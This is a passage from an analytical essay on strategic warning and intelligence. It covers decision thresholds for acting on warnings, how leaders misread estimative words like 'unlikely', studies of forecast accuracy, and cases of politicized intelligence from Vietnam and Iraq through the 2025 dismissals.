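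One explanation they considered, but did not test directly, is that voters can't see the damage that preparation prevented. A warning that works presents the same difficulty. They also suggested that the government may have spent too much on airport security after September 11 because the public could see it and cared about it. Their result is therefore weak grounds for assuming that voters would punish a visible response to a frightening enemy.

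Later surveys suggest that voters value prevention more than the election results imply. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. When they asked which kind of spending the government should put first, 69 percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. They also described a governor who raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for one or the other. The governor gained 3.3 times as much support by spending more on prevention as by spending more on relief. A second survey in 2023, after worry about Covid had faded, again found a strong preference for prevention.

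People who say they want prevention may vote differently, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at ballot measures. Voters approved 82 percent of the 11 disaster-prevention measures that legislatures put on general-election ballots, compared with 75 percent of all legislature-referred measures over a similar period. The sample is small, and legislatures may choose favorable moments to hold these votes. The researchers suggest that voters seldom hear about prevention spending and so cannot reward it. They also cite a study in which state legislators underestimated how much their constituents cared about it.

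Both sides cite the same 2021 study by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino. According to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), the study found that people oppose preparedness spending because they have missing or mistaken information about its benefits, not because they lack personal experience of disasters. Gilens and colleagues point out that the study's median respondent gave preparedness 48 percent of an imaginary disaster budget, which suggests little opposition. If poor information is the problem, a president could earn credit for a levee by publicizing it. Earning credit for acting on secret intelligence would be harder, because explaining the action might expose the source.

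### Smaller steps and agreed triggers

Alexander George and Jane Holl named this difficulty in their 1997 report for the Carnegie Corporation, *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*. A leader who accepts a warning has to decide how to respond, and may prefer to avoid the decision. They observed that specialists agree early warning is essential for preventing slowly developing crises, but may disagree about which preventive measures to use. In the terms used here, two officials can accept the same p and still disagree about e.

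A leader can often avoid an all-or-nothing choice by taking smaller steps first. The table uses invented costs for the attack that would cause a loss of 40.

| Response | Cost alone | Cost with blame | Share of loss prevented | Threshold alone | Threshold with blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly more reconnaissance | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Cancel leave and disperse aircraft | 0.2 | 0.4 | 15% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
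| Call up all reserves | 1 | 4 | 50% | 5% | 20% |

A leader who puts the chance of attack at 9 percent and fears blame will not call up the reserves, but he still has good reason to take both smaller steps. Reconnaissance may also show whether a call-up is necessary, a benefit the table leaves out.

Some drawbacks of a large response are just as great with a small one, as Elazar pointed out when Dayan wanted a smaller call-up in 1973. A small response can also reassure the people who make it, as Short's precautions against sabotage did at Pearl Harbor. A step that a government can easily reverse is less likely to impress an enemy, for the reason Slantchev gives, so leaders who want to deter the enemy may have to choose one they cannot quietly undo.

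Planning a response in advance makes it faster, so it costs less and prevents more of the loss. The former officer in The Cipher Brief recommends rehearsing decisions before a crisis and naming an official responsible for turning warnings into action. He also wants senior leaders to defend subordinates who acted prudently on a warning that proved wrong. Robert Haddick writes in *Foreign Policy* that governments should keep military and diplomatic reserves for the surprises that will come anyway. He thinks policymakers should either change course after a warning or acknowledge why they have not. Writing down the reason would at least let them check it when circumstances change. But a plan tends to fit the attack its planners expect. In 1981, British officials had thought about each step of a gradual Argentine campaign, but Argentina then skipped most of those steps.

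Leaders can also agree beforehand which signs will trigger which measures. Davis recommends that policymakers help choose the dangers to watch, the indicators and the thresholds, so that they will recognize their own reasoning in a warning when it arrives. Agreeing on the rule beforehand also spreads the blame for a false alarm, because everyone accepted it while things were calm.

Triggers set in advance have a discouraging record. In 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed forces to cross the 38th parallel only if China had not threatened to intervene, but when Zhou Enlai made that threat, officials explained it away. In 1990 the American watch conditions rose on schedule, but they called for more intelligence work, not for moving forces. A trigger has little value unless it commits someone to a particular act. But an enemy who learns of such a commitment can stay just below the trigger,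 or set it off with repeated exercises until the victim relaxes it.

### Does the formula excuse negligence?

A careless leader could defend almost any inaction by claiming afterward that he had thought the danger small and the response expensive, because he chooses the numbers and nobody can check what he believed at the time. This is a serious objection to using the formula as a defense, but it can also show that a leader was negligent.

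In early 1982, Britain did not take inexpensive precautions against an Argentine invasion of the Falklands, such as sending a submarine and, unlike in 1977, letting Argentina know about it. Suppose that this would have cost 1, that a war would cost 1,000, and that the submarine had one chance in ten of preventing the war. Sending it would have been worthwhile if the probability of war was above 1 percent. Given the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessment of July 1981, ministers in early 1982 would have struggled to defend a lower estimate for the weeks ahead.

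Kuwait in 1990 is a harder case. Charles Allen put the chance of some Iraqi operation at better than 60 percent. Even if only a quarter of those operations would have been full conquests, there was a 15 percent chance of losing the country. That was enough to justify modest measures, such as moving a carrier closer or telling the emir plainly what American analysts feared. Whether it justified more depended on how likely a show of force was to stop Saddam, which nobody knew, and on how much Kuwait mattered to the United States, which Bush's government settled only after the invasion. A government that has not decided what it would fight for cannot work out how likely an attack must be before it should act, and leaving its commitments undecided may be more negligent than not acting on the warning.

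Leaders can also change, before any warning arrives, how likely an attack must be to justify acting. Israel's threshold for mobilizing in October 1973 should have been very low, because its defense depended on calling up the reserves in time. A workable plan for the regular forces to hold both fronts alone would have raised the threshold, and an estimate of "low probability" would then have been a better reason to wait.

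## Do leaders understand how likely analysts say a threat is?

A leader can compare a threat with his action threshold only if he knows how likely analysts think it is, and they usually tell him in words rather than numbers. Zeira's "low probability" in October 1973 could have meant one chance in a hundred, which might not have justified calling up the reserves, or one in five, which might plainly have justified it. Estimative language is the words or numbers analysts use to express how likely something is and how sure they are.

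### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies issued an estimate on the danger to Yugoslavia, a communist country that had broken with Moscow. It concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he said his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who, like his colleagues, had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20 percent to 80 percent.

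The board members had agreed on a phrase without agreeing on how likely an attack was, which worried Kent more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. *NIE-29/1* (1951), a review that May, still used the phrase, although by then Kent presumably knew what was wrong with it. No attack came, but that did not prove any of the board members wrong, because even an 80 percent chance of attack leaves a 20 percent chance of none.

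*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how a vague phrase misled President Kennedy about the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of Cuban exiles in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30 percent chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but told Kennedy in a written report that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favorable.

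In 1951 the readers inferred lower odds than Kent meant, and in 1961 Kennedy inferred higher odds than the Joint Chiefs meant. Leaders therefore can't avoid such misunderstandings by always adjusting their interpretation of these phrases in the same direction.

### The official scales

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded by matching words to numbers. They began with 11 phrases, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support, so they settled on a chart with five, from "almost certain" (about 93 percent) to "almost certainly not" (about 7 percent). Many colleagues ignored the chart or laughed at it. Kent called his most determined opponents "poets" because they thought a writer could convey only a general impression of likelihood. He dropped the idea of an agreed vocabulary.

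The United States and Britain now each have a standard scale for expressing likelihood. The American scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| American term | Range | British term | Range |
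|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
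| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British scales mostly agree, but a 42 percent chance of invasion is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British scale also has no term for exactly 50 percent.

The scales are coarsest at low probabilities, where a leader worried about surprise most needs detail. On the American scale, the chance of attack could triple from 6 to 18 percent and analysts would still call it "very unlikely". In the earlier example of calling up the reserves, the threshold for acting was 5 percent, or 20 percent if the leader feared blame for a false alarm. "Very unlikely" covers the whole range between them. Kent thought readers needed reminding that analysts who call an event unlikely mean it has about one chance in four of happening. A leader who hears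 that war is "unlikely" and moves on may be ignoring a danger that justifies expensive precautions.

### How readers interpret the words

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon to put a percentage on common expressions of likelihood. They largely agreed about some of them. For example, 99 percent of the analysts put "almost certainly" within ten points of 90, and 90 percent put "probably" within ten points of 75.

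The analysts did not agree on what "possibly", "might" or "we believe" meant. Most answers for "serious possibility" fell between 25 and 95 percent. One question used a sentence from an intelligence document, with the names changed, about a country that had respected American power: "we do not expect them to change this basic attitude". Wark asked how likely further provocations were, given that sentence, and only 22 percent of the analysts came within ten points of the most common answer.

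Policy officers also tended to assign lower odds to the words than analysts did. Their most common figure for "highly likely" was 80 percent, compared with 90 percent among analysts. A policy officer could therefore think a threat was less likely than the analyst meant, even when both thought they understood the warning.

"Unlikely" may be the most misleading word on the American scale. Wark's respondents mostly took it to mean between 10 and 30 percent, but it now officially covers 20 to 45. If readers today interpret it the same way, an analyst who writes "unlikely" and means 40 percent will leave them thinking of about 20. The survey was informal and is some sixty years old, so it is only a reason to suspect that today's readers misunderstand the word.

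In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu, Dhami and Mandel (2017) built scales that match words such as "likely" to numerical probabilities, based on evidence of how people use the words. Readers understood these scales better than the ones then in use at Britain's Defence Intelligence and at the National Intelligence Council, which produces the main American intelligence estimates. The British government says it has since chosen terms that match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible.

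Leaders also can't make much use of a probability scale they never see. British assessments print the yardstick, but the American directive requires analysts only to use the scale's words and does not require them to print the ranges those words stand for.

When a report gives no number, readers may interpret its wording according to their own opinions. To score the accuracy of worded American reports, researchers had people read them and convert the wording into probabilities. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on that work, found that the conversions closely followed the readers' personal forecasts. The reports may have persuaded the readers. But if the readers were interpreting the wording to suit what they already thought, a leader who is already sure that no attack is coming may take "possible"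 to mean "very unlikely".

### Probability and confidence

The probability of an attack is how likely analysts think it is, and their confidence is how good a basis they have for that estimate. Most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, while an analyst with one untested source might give a 50 percent chance of war with low confidence. Under British guidance, analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information, the rigor of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is.

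Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that a statement of confidence is most useful when it shows how far the estimate might move as new information arrives. Suppose that two analysts both put the chance of attack at 30 percent, that satellite pictures will arrive tomorrow, and that a leader would mobilize if the chance were above 20 percent. The first analyst knows the subject well and expects the pictures to move her estimate to 25 or 35 percent. The second has very little evidence. He thinks there is one chance in three that the pictures will show bridging equipment, which would raise his estimate to 80 percent. Otherwise, it would fall to 5. A leader who has to decide today should treat the two estimates alike. If he can safely wait a day, waiting gains him nothing with the first analyst, because he would mobilize at either 25 or 35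 percent, but with the second it could prevent a needless mobilization.

Confidence and probability are easy to confuse because in ordinary speech "I'm confident it will happen" means that it is likely. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) write in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define confidence. To prevent confusion, the American directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

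Intelligence agencies have also confused likelihood with confidence. Their 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the American presidential election included a seven-step probability scale but used none of its terms in the key judgments. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought this was less likely than the other two agencies did or only thought the evidence was weaker. According to NIU, the intelligence agencies' own university, the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons also used confidence language without explaining it.

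Confusing low confidence with low probability is dangerous because most early warnings rest on thin evidence. A leader who makes this mistake will set a warning aside when he should be sending people to find out more.

### How good the forecasts are

Leaders also need to know whether they can trust analysts' probabilities. The best evidence comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which studied 1,514 forecasts made between March 2005 and December 2011 by 15 Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. In their internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast a probability from 0 to 10 chances out of 10, but they left these numbers out of the finished reports. Outside experts then judged whether the events had happened.

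In 94 percent of their forecasts, the analysts were on the right side of 50 percent. Their average score was 0.074 (lower is better), compared with 0.28 for the officials surveyed in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, although the questions were different. They were also well calibrated, meaning that events they called 75 percent likely happened about that often. Their estimates were still typically about 13 points from the true frequency, mostly because they were underconfident and stayed too close to the middle of the scale. The underconfidence was worse for difficult forecasts and for those that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes suspect that analysts who must answer to skeptical managers and officials learn to be cautious.

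The study left out about 16 percent of the forecasts because they used words such as "could" or "might", which the division thought too vague to convert to a number. It also left out a fifth of the forecasts that had numbers, mostly because the outcome was ambiguous. Scoring either group as uncertain made the results only slightly worse. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* extended the work to 2,013 forecasts expressed in words, again found good calibration and underconfidence, and rejected the idea that the topics had simply been easy.

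Mandel and Barnes showed that making the forecasts more extreme improved their calibration. Their simplified correction turned 75 percent into 90, and 10 percent into zero. This would be risky for warnings of war. One of their sample forecasts gave one chance in ten that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The correction would turn this into zero, which is below any threshold for action. It improves the average because most events of that kind never happen, but a missed war counts no more in that average than a missed election result. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies not to copy the correction until each has studied its own forecasts.

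### What rounding to words loses

Friedman and his colleagues tested whether information is lost when precise numerical forecasts are put into words. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015, on 380 questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the category it fell into, so that 60 percent became 67.5, the middle of "likely" on the American scale, and measured how much worse the scores became. The table gives the average loss for everyone and for "superforecasters", the top 2 percent each year.

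| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The American scale of 2015 | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |
| Seven equal steps | 1.9% worse | 40% worse |
| Three levels, as with confidence ratings | 11.8% worse | 236% worse |
| Two levels, as with "we assess" or "we judge" | 31.4% worse | 562% worse |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their errors were so small to begin with. Most people lost very little accuracy with the present American scale, so on this evidence the scale is not a serious obstacle. Phrases such as "we believe" are much worse. However, the true loss is probably larger, because the method assumes that the reader translates each word into exactly the right number, which Wark's respondents did not.

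The forecasters were volunteers, and they predicted only 76 days ahead on average. They gave their probabilities as numbers, so Friedman and colleagues had to infer how much accuracy the forecasters would have lost by using words.

### The search for Osama bin Laden

In the best-known recent case, American officials used numerical probabilities and still disagreed. They were debating in the spring of 2011 whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser count roughly 40 intelligence reviews of the question, besides several meetings with President Obama. According to WUSF (2014), a public radio station, two published accounts put the CIA's lead analyst at 90 or 95 percent sure that bin Laden was there, its deputy director at 60 percent and other analysts at 40 percent. Obama ordered the raid, which killed bin Laden, and said a week later that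 it had still been "a 55-45 situation".

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a leader can always reduce such a range to a single figure. If Obama had trusted the estimates of 95, 60 and 40 percent equally, their average would have been 65 percent. If he had given the lead analyst's 95 percent half as much weight as each of the others, it would have been 59 percent. For a decision that cannot wait, the leader needs only the average, because the expected gains and losses depend on it and not on the spread. If the raid was worth ordering at 40 percent, the argument over higher figures did not matter to the decision.

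The economist John Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, rejects Friedman and Zeckhauser's view that Obama had concluded the odds were about 50/50. Kay quotes Obama's complaint that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". He thinks Obama had accepted that he did not know whether bin Laden was there and had to decide anyway.

Kay may be right about what Obama meant, but a president who orders a raid has still treated the chance of success as high enough to justify it. It would have helped Obama more to learn why his advisers differed. If they had the same facts and weighed them differently, a rough average was reasonable. If the lead analyst had seen something the others had not, that analyst's estimate deserved more weight.

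### How decision-makers react to numbers

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser ran survey experiments on national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather more information. This is the opposite of what some officials fear, which is that numbers make leaders reckless by making guesses seem scientific.

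The readiness to seek information is clearly useful when leaders are warned, since so many surprises involved leaders who asked no further questions. The caution is harder to interpret, because a leader warned of an attack runs a risk whether he mobilizes or waits, and a general reluctance to take risks could push him toward either choice.

The same experiments found that using numbers made participants more overconfident when they estimated probabilities themselves, as analysts do, especially if they were poor judges to begin with. The researchers think training may correct this, and *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* found that two minutes of reading reduced overconfidence among officials.

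### Objections to numbers

The British government says it uses words because numbers would seem too precise, since most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data. An American textbook similarly asks how a six-in-ten chance differs from a seven-in-ten chance, beyond greater conviction. But "about 30 percent" is no more precise than "unlikely" on a scale that defines the word as 25 to 35 percent, and it avoids the risk that readers will take "unlikely" to mean 10 percent. About three-quarters of the estimates in the forecasting tournaments were multiples of five, so those forecasters were not claiming great precision either. Analysts could give a rounded number or a range next to the word, as Friedman and colleagues suggest.

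Analysts also have a personal reason to avoid numbers. If an analyst says 20 percent and the attack comes, many people will say he was wrong, but nobody can prove a "serious possibility" wrong. Kent noticed that his colleagues liked phrases that sounded definite but freed them from responsibility. The fear of blame is reasonable, because a single event can hardly show whether 20 percent was a good estimate, though a record of many estimates can. Of 50 events that an analyst puts at 20 percent, about ten should happen, and an agency that keeps score can defend an analyst with such a record. Scoring might also correct underconfidence. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that constantly telling analysts to beware of overconfidence will make them underconfident and their reports less informative.

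Canada's solution was to keep the numerical probabilities inside the office. Managers could use them to check their analysts' accuracy, but leaders still had to guess what the words for likelihood meant.

The most difficult objection concerns events with no track record. Kent himself thought some things could not be estimated, and that for these analysts should write "possible", without an adjective, to alert the reader to plan for the contingency. By that rule, "possible" was the right word for China's entry into Korea while Mao was undecided. Kent also complained that officials would not accept "it is impossible to estimate" and would threaten to get a figure from somebody less qualified.

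*Subjective Probability and International Politics* replies that nearly all important judgments about world politics are subjective, and that anyone who thinks such a judgment contains any insight can express it as a number. The logic is convincing, since an analyst who would be astonished by a war next month but unsurprised by one within ten years already has rough probabilities in mind. But it does not show that the numbers would be accurate. The Canadian forecasts and the tournament questions mostly concerned the next few months. Neither study separately reported how accurately people forecast unprecedented events, and many warnings about AI concern such events.

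A rough estimate can be enough for a decision. If a precaution is worth taking at a 1 percent risk, the leader needs to know only whether the analysts think the risk is higher than that, and they may be able to tell him even if they can't choose between 5 percent and 20. If they write only "possible", he has to guess, and his guess will probably be close to what he believed before he read the report.

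## Should analysts keep their distance from leaders or try to persuade them?

An accurate, clearly written estimate can still fail if leaders distrust the analysts who wrote it, which is a risk when analysts keep their distance. Analysts who work closely with leaders risk adjusting their estimates to please them. American intelligence officers have argued since 1949 about which danger is worse.

### Kent and Kendall

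Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, ran research for America's wartime intelligence service. After the war, the State Department took over his research staff and scattered it among the regional bureaus, where analysts worked directly for the officials who made policy. Kent resigned. In *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949), he argued that analysts should work in a separate organization, because he thought even good management would not stop them from slanting their findings toward what a policymaking boss wished or feared. He thought analysts could compare courses of action on request but should not choose one.

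Kent's *Strategic Intelligence* is more balanced than his reputation as the advocate of distance suggests. Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* points out that Kent also told analysts to press leaders for guidance, and conceded that being too far from policy was a greater danger than being too close. He later became more protective of analysts' independence, warning a colleague that those who "go downtown" would begin "to serve power rather than truth".

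Willmoore Kendall, a Yale political scientist who had worked briefly as an intelligence analyst, attacked the book in a review that same year. He accused Kent and the intelligence agencies of a "compulsive preoccupation with prediction", as if the future were a tape already printed inside a machine for analysts to read out. Kendall wanted analysts to tell elected leaders which factors would decide an outcome and which of those the United States could influence. He also objected that analysts who had to ignore American policy could never discuss the alternatives to it.

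The CIA's October 1950 memorandum on China illustrates his point. It would have been more useful if it had estimated how stopping MacArthur's army short of the Yalu would change the odds of Chinese intervention, but that would also have drawn the CIA into an argument with MacArthur.

Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986, adopted much of Kendall's position. He had served on the White House staff and complained that CIA analysts knew how every government in the world worked except their own. He wanted analysts to explain in every assessment what it meant for American policy, and to be "down in the trenches with the policymakers". Davis, who was teaching CIA analysts at the time, recalls that they regularly cited Kent to resist him.

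### Irrelevance and agreement

Kent came to think that the right distance depended on the task. *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis, 2003) uses his penciled notes to reconstruct lectures he gave to trainees after he retired. On warning, Kent thought analysts and officials were too far apart. "Warning is like love—it takes two to make it," he said. Officials know that analysts warn too often because they dread missing something, and that a warning takes little effort to write, while responding to even a minor crisis in a small country might mean meetings and cables for a hundred people. So officials decide for themselves which warnings deserve attention. According to Davis, a government commission reached a similar view in 1996. It judged that lack of contact with analysts led leaders to ignore analysis more often than close contact corrupted it.

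Kent thought analysts and leaders were sometimes too close in their views of an adversary's intentions. In September 1962 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba. After the missiles turned up, Kent asked the government's four leading experts on the Soviet Union what they had believed beforehand, and all four admitted they had agreed with the estimate. Kent called an estimate that matches its readers' opinion a "Siamese twin". Neither the analysts nor their readers have any reason to reopen such an estimate.

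Nobody had pressured the analysts who wrote the Cuba estimate. They worked in Kent's own office, which had the independence he had recommended. Even when a separate organization protects analysts from orders, it can't protect them from assumptions everyone around them shares. Israel had much the same problem in 1973.

### What politicization means

The political scientist Joshua Rovner defines politicization in SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence* as "the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences". Either leaders or analysts can do it. The definition excludes ordinary contact between them, a leader's complaint that a report is sloppy, and honest agreement on a mistaken view. Richard Betts uses the word more loosely, and thinks it can be healthy to present a judgment in a way that engages leaders' concerns, as long as their preferences never determine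 the judgment.

The table separates four things that critics call politicization.

| Form | What happens | Effect on the judgment | Where evidence might be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pressure | A leader or manager orders a change, or rewards and punishes analysts | It changes | Altered drafts, orders, dismissals |
| Selective use | A leader publicizes only the parts that suit him | None, but the public gets a distorted version | Differences between secret and public texts |
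| Anticipation | Analysts guess what leaders want and supply it | It changes, or nobody writes it down | Mostly testimony |
| Analysts' own preferences | Analysts slant their findings toward a policy they favor | It changes | Interviews, and errors that keep favoring one policy |

Golikov seems to have anticipated what Stalin wanted to hear in his March 1941 report, though Stalin's treatment of people who disagreed with him makes it hard to tell anticipation from pressure. Rovner classes selective use as neglect, because a leader who uses only the convenient parts of a report is ignoring the rest.

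Scholars give less attention to analysts' own preferences, but *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square* (Warner, 2019) describes a good example. From 1965 to 1970, CIA economists insisted that North Vietnam was not shipping arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville, even as evidence accumulated that it was. They conceded in 1970, when the officers who had overthrown Cambodia's ruler produced proof. A CIA historian later interviewed the surviving participants and found that some had been determined not to give the Pentagon or the White House an excuse to expand the war into Cambodia. President Nixon had suspected this at the time and wanted to fire anyone who had deliberately slanted the analysis.

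### Rovner's account

Leaders sometimes bend intelligence even though no law obliges them to follow it. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, argues that they do it to win support at home for controversial policies to which they have committed themselves. An intelligence agency's endorsement is unusually persuasive because the public assumes that the agency knows secrets. Rovner therefore expects politicization when a leader has both made a strong public commitment and met substantial domestic opposition. Otherwise, a leader who dislikes an estimate can ignore it.

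Rovner tested this on three pairs of cases, including the Johnson administration, which first ignored its intelligence on Vietnam and later politicized it. The theory covers only modern democracies, so it does not explain Golikov, and it does not cover every dispute inside a democracy either. SMU's *Is Someone Politicizing Intelligence on ISIS?* discusses an alleged quarrel between the DIA and Central Command over the war against the Islamic State. Rovner thought the administration's commitment was uncertain and its opponents unfocused, which might be why there was no evidence that the administration had interfered.

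Lamanna (2011) argues that Americans keep analysts further from policymakers than the British do because of how the US government is structured. In his account, the United States has less secrecy, less centralized politics and larger agencies, all of which make politicizing intelligence more tempting. Rovner found explanations based on organizations or individuals less satisfying than his own.

### Vietnam, 1967

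In 1967 President Johnson was telling a doubtful public that the United States was winning in Vietnam. The military command in Saigon counted just under 300,000 enemy troops, while CIA analysts, most persistently Sam Adams, thought the figure was nearer 500,000. Much of the difference came from part-time militia, whom the command wanted to leave out. Its officers worried in cables that a higher total would undermine their claims of progress. The CIA gave way that autumn, and its director, Richard Helms, signed an estimate that left the militia out of the total. Less than three months later, the enemy launched the Tet Offensive, its largest attack of the war so far.

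Both of Rovner's conditions were present, and the officers' concern about publicity is evidence that the dispute was about more than how to count. But people could reasonably disagree about whether to count poorly armed villagers as soldiers, and no one could have worked out from a larger total when or where the attack would come.

### The Gates hearings, 1991

When President George H. W. Bush nominated Gates to run the CIA, former colleagues accused him of having slanted analysis to suit William Casey, the agency's director under Reagan. Casey also sat in Reagan's cabinet, so he both produced and consumed intelligence. Melvin Goodman, a former division chief for Soviet affairs, was the leading accuser, and Harold Ford, a former acting chairman of the National Intelligence Council, also testified against the nomination. Other colleagues defended Gates, who denied the charge. The Senate confirmed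 him 64 to 31.

The senators released some of the disputed papers, which are listed in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Nomination of Robert M. Gates* (1992). They included a comparison of three drafts of a 1981 estimate on terrorism and an April 1985 assessment of the attempt to kill Pope John Paul II, subtitled "the Case for Soviet Involvement". A CIA memorandum setting out the case against followed in May. A one-sided paper may be slanted, but agencies also commission such papers to test an argument, and a manager who rejects a draft may be correcting poor work. The important questions are whether readers knew the paper was one-sided and whether they also received the opposing case.

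### Iraq, 2002

Rovner's strongest case is Iraq, where the politicized intelligence was a warning. He sets out the evidence in FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011). Until mid-2002, American and British analysts suspected that Iraq still had some banned weapons but were candid about how little they knew. Then both governments needed to convince skeptical publics, and the estimates became more certain. In October the American agencies judged that Iraq had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agent, although no earlier estimate had gone above 100. They had no new information to support the upper figure, which was based on the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 war.

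Officials mostly put pressure on analysts by questioning them repeatedly. Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA official, said that when officials keep telling analysts to look again, the analysts concentrate on one thing "because you know that's what your political masters want to hear". The intelligence was then used selectively. The public version of the October estimate dropped phrases such as "we judge" and played down disagreements among the agencies. In London, a member of the prime minister's communications staff suggested publishing the government's dossier in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, and wrote of its claims, "The more we advertise that unsupported assertions…come from intelligence, the better."

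Official American inquiries in 2004 and 2005 found no evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' judgments. They may have been looking for orders and threats, which are easier to find than analysts anticipating what leaders wanted. But analysts also had their own reason to exaggerate, because their agencies had recently been blamed for missing the September 11 plot. Repeated questioning isn't improper in itself, and several leaders in earlier sections would have done better to question analysts more. A fairer test is whether officials questioned the answers they liked as hard as the ones they disliked, and Rovner's evidence suggests they did not. When inspectors returned to Iraq and found no revived weapons programs, neither government's agencies seriously reconsidered their judgments.

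American analysts kept more distance from their leaders than British analysts did, and it protected them no better.

### The removals of 2025

In March 2025 President Trump invoked a wartime law to deport Venezuelans, claiming that Venezuela's government directed the gang Tren de Aragua. In April the National Intelligence Council concluded that the government probably did not direct the gang. In May Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, removed the council's acting chairman, Mike Collins, and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence.

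In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the director of the DIA. Officials cited a "loss of confidence" without elaborating. Two months earlier, a leaked preliminary assessment by the agency had suggested that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, while Trump was insisting that they had obliterated it.

Rovner's conditions fit both cases, since Trump had committed himself publicly and faced strong opposition. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the officials lost their jobs for contradicting him, and presidents may legitimately replace intelligence chiefs they distrust. The reason Gabbard's office gave also fits a pattern that Warner thinks scholars have neglected, in which politicians allege politicization to gain an advantage in a policy dispute. Such a charge is easier to assess when the accuser identifies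 the faulty analysis. The CIA partly did this when it retracted or revised 19 reports as biased and posted redacted versions of three. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, a former senior intelligence officer who read those three argues that they met professional standards.

The effects on analysts are harder to document. In a Reuters report from shortly before the November 2026 elections (The Straits Times, *'Little lily pads'*), two former officials and one current official said that some analysts now avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views, but did not say on which topics. The CIA also stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025, though a version of the report on Drudge Retort, *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, adds that it has recently begun co-writing some again. Five current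 and former officials said that none of the council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran. Gabbard's old office replied that output was close to its historic trend. In Homeland Security Newswire's *What They Want to Hear*, a former White House official who briefed a vice president makes the broader accusation that the firings are teaching analysts to keep quiet. She lost her own post in 2025, so she has a stake as well as direct experience.

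A leader who frightens his analysts puts himself in danger, because their reassurances become less reliable. Suppose he thinks there is a 10 percent chance of attack, and that his analysts would raise an alarm in 70 percent of cases when an attack was coming and 10 percent of cases when it was not. If they report no danger, he should lower his estimate to about 4 percent. If fear silences half of those who would have raised the alarm, he should lower it only to about 7 percent. He probably does not know that they are staying silent, because they have no reason to tell him.

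### Warning as persuasion

Kissinger reportedly complained that he had been warned but not convinced, which implies that the person giving the warning is responsible for convincing the leader. *Warning About War* (2020), by Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, treats warning as persuasive communication. If this view is right, an analyst has to consider what would convince a particular leader as well as what the enemy is doing.

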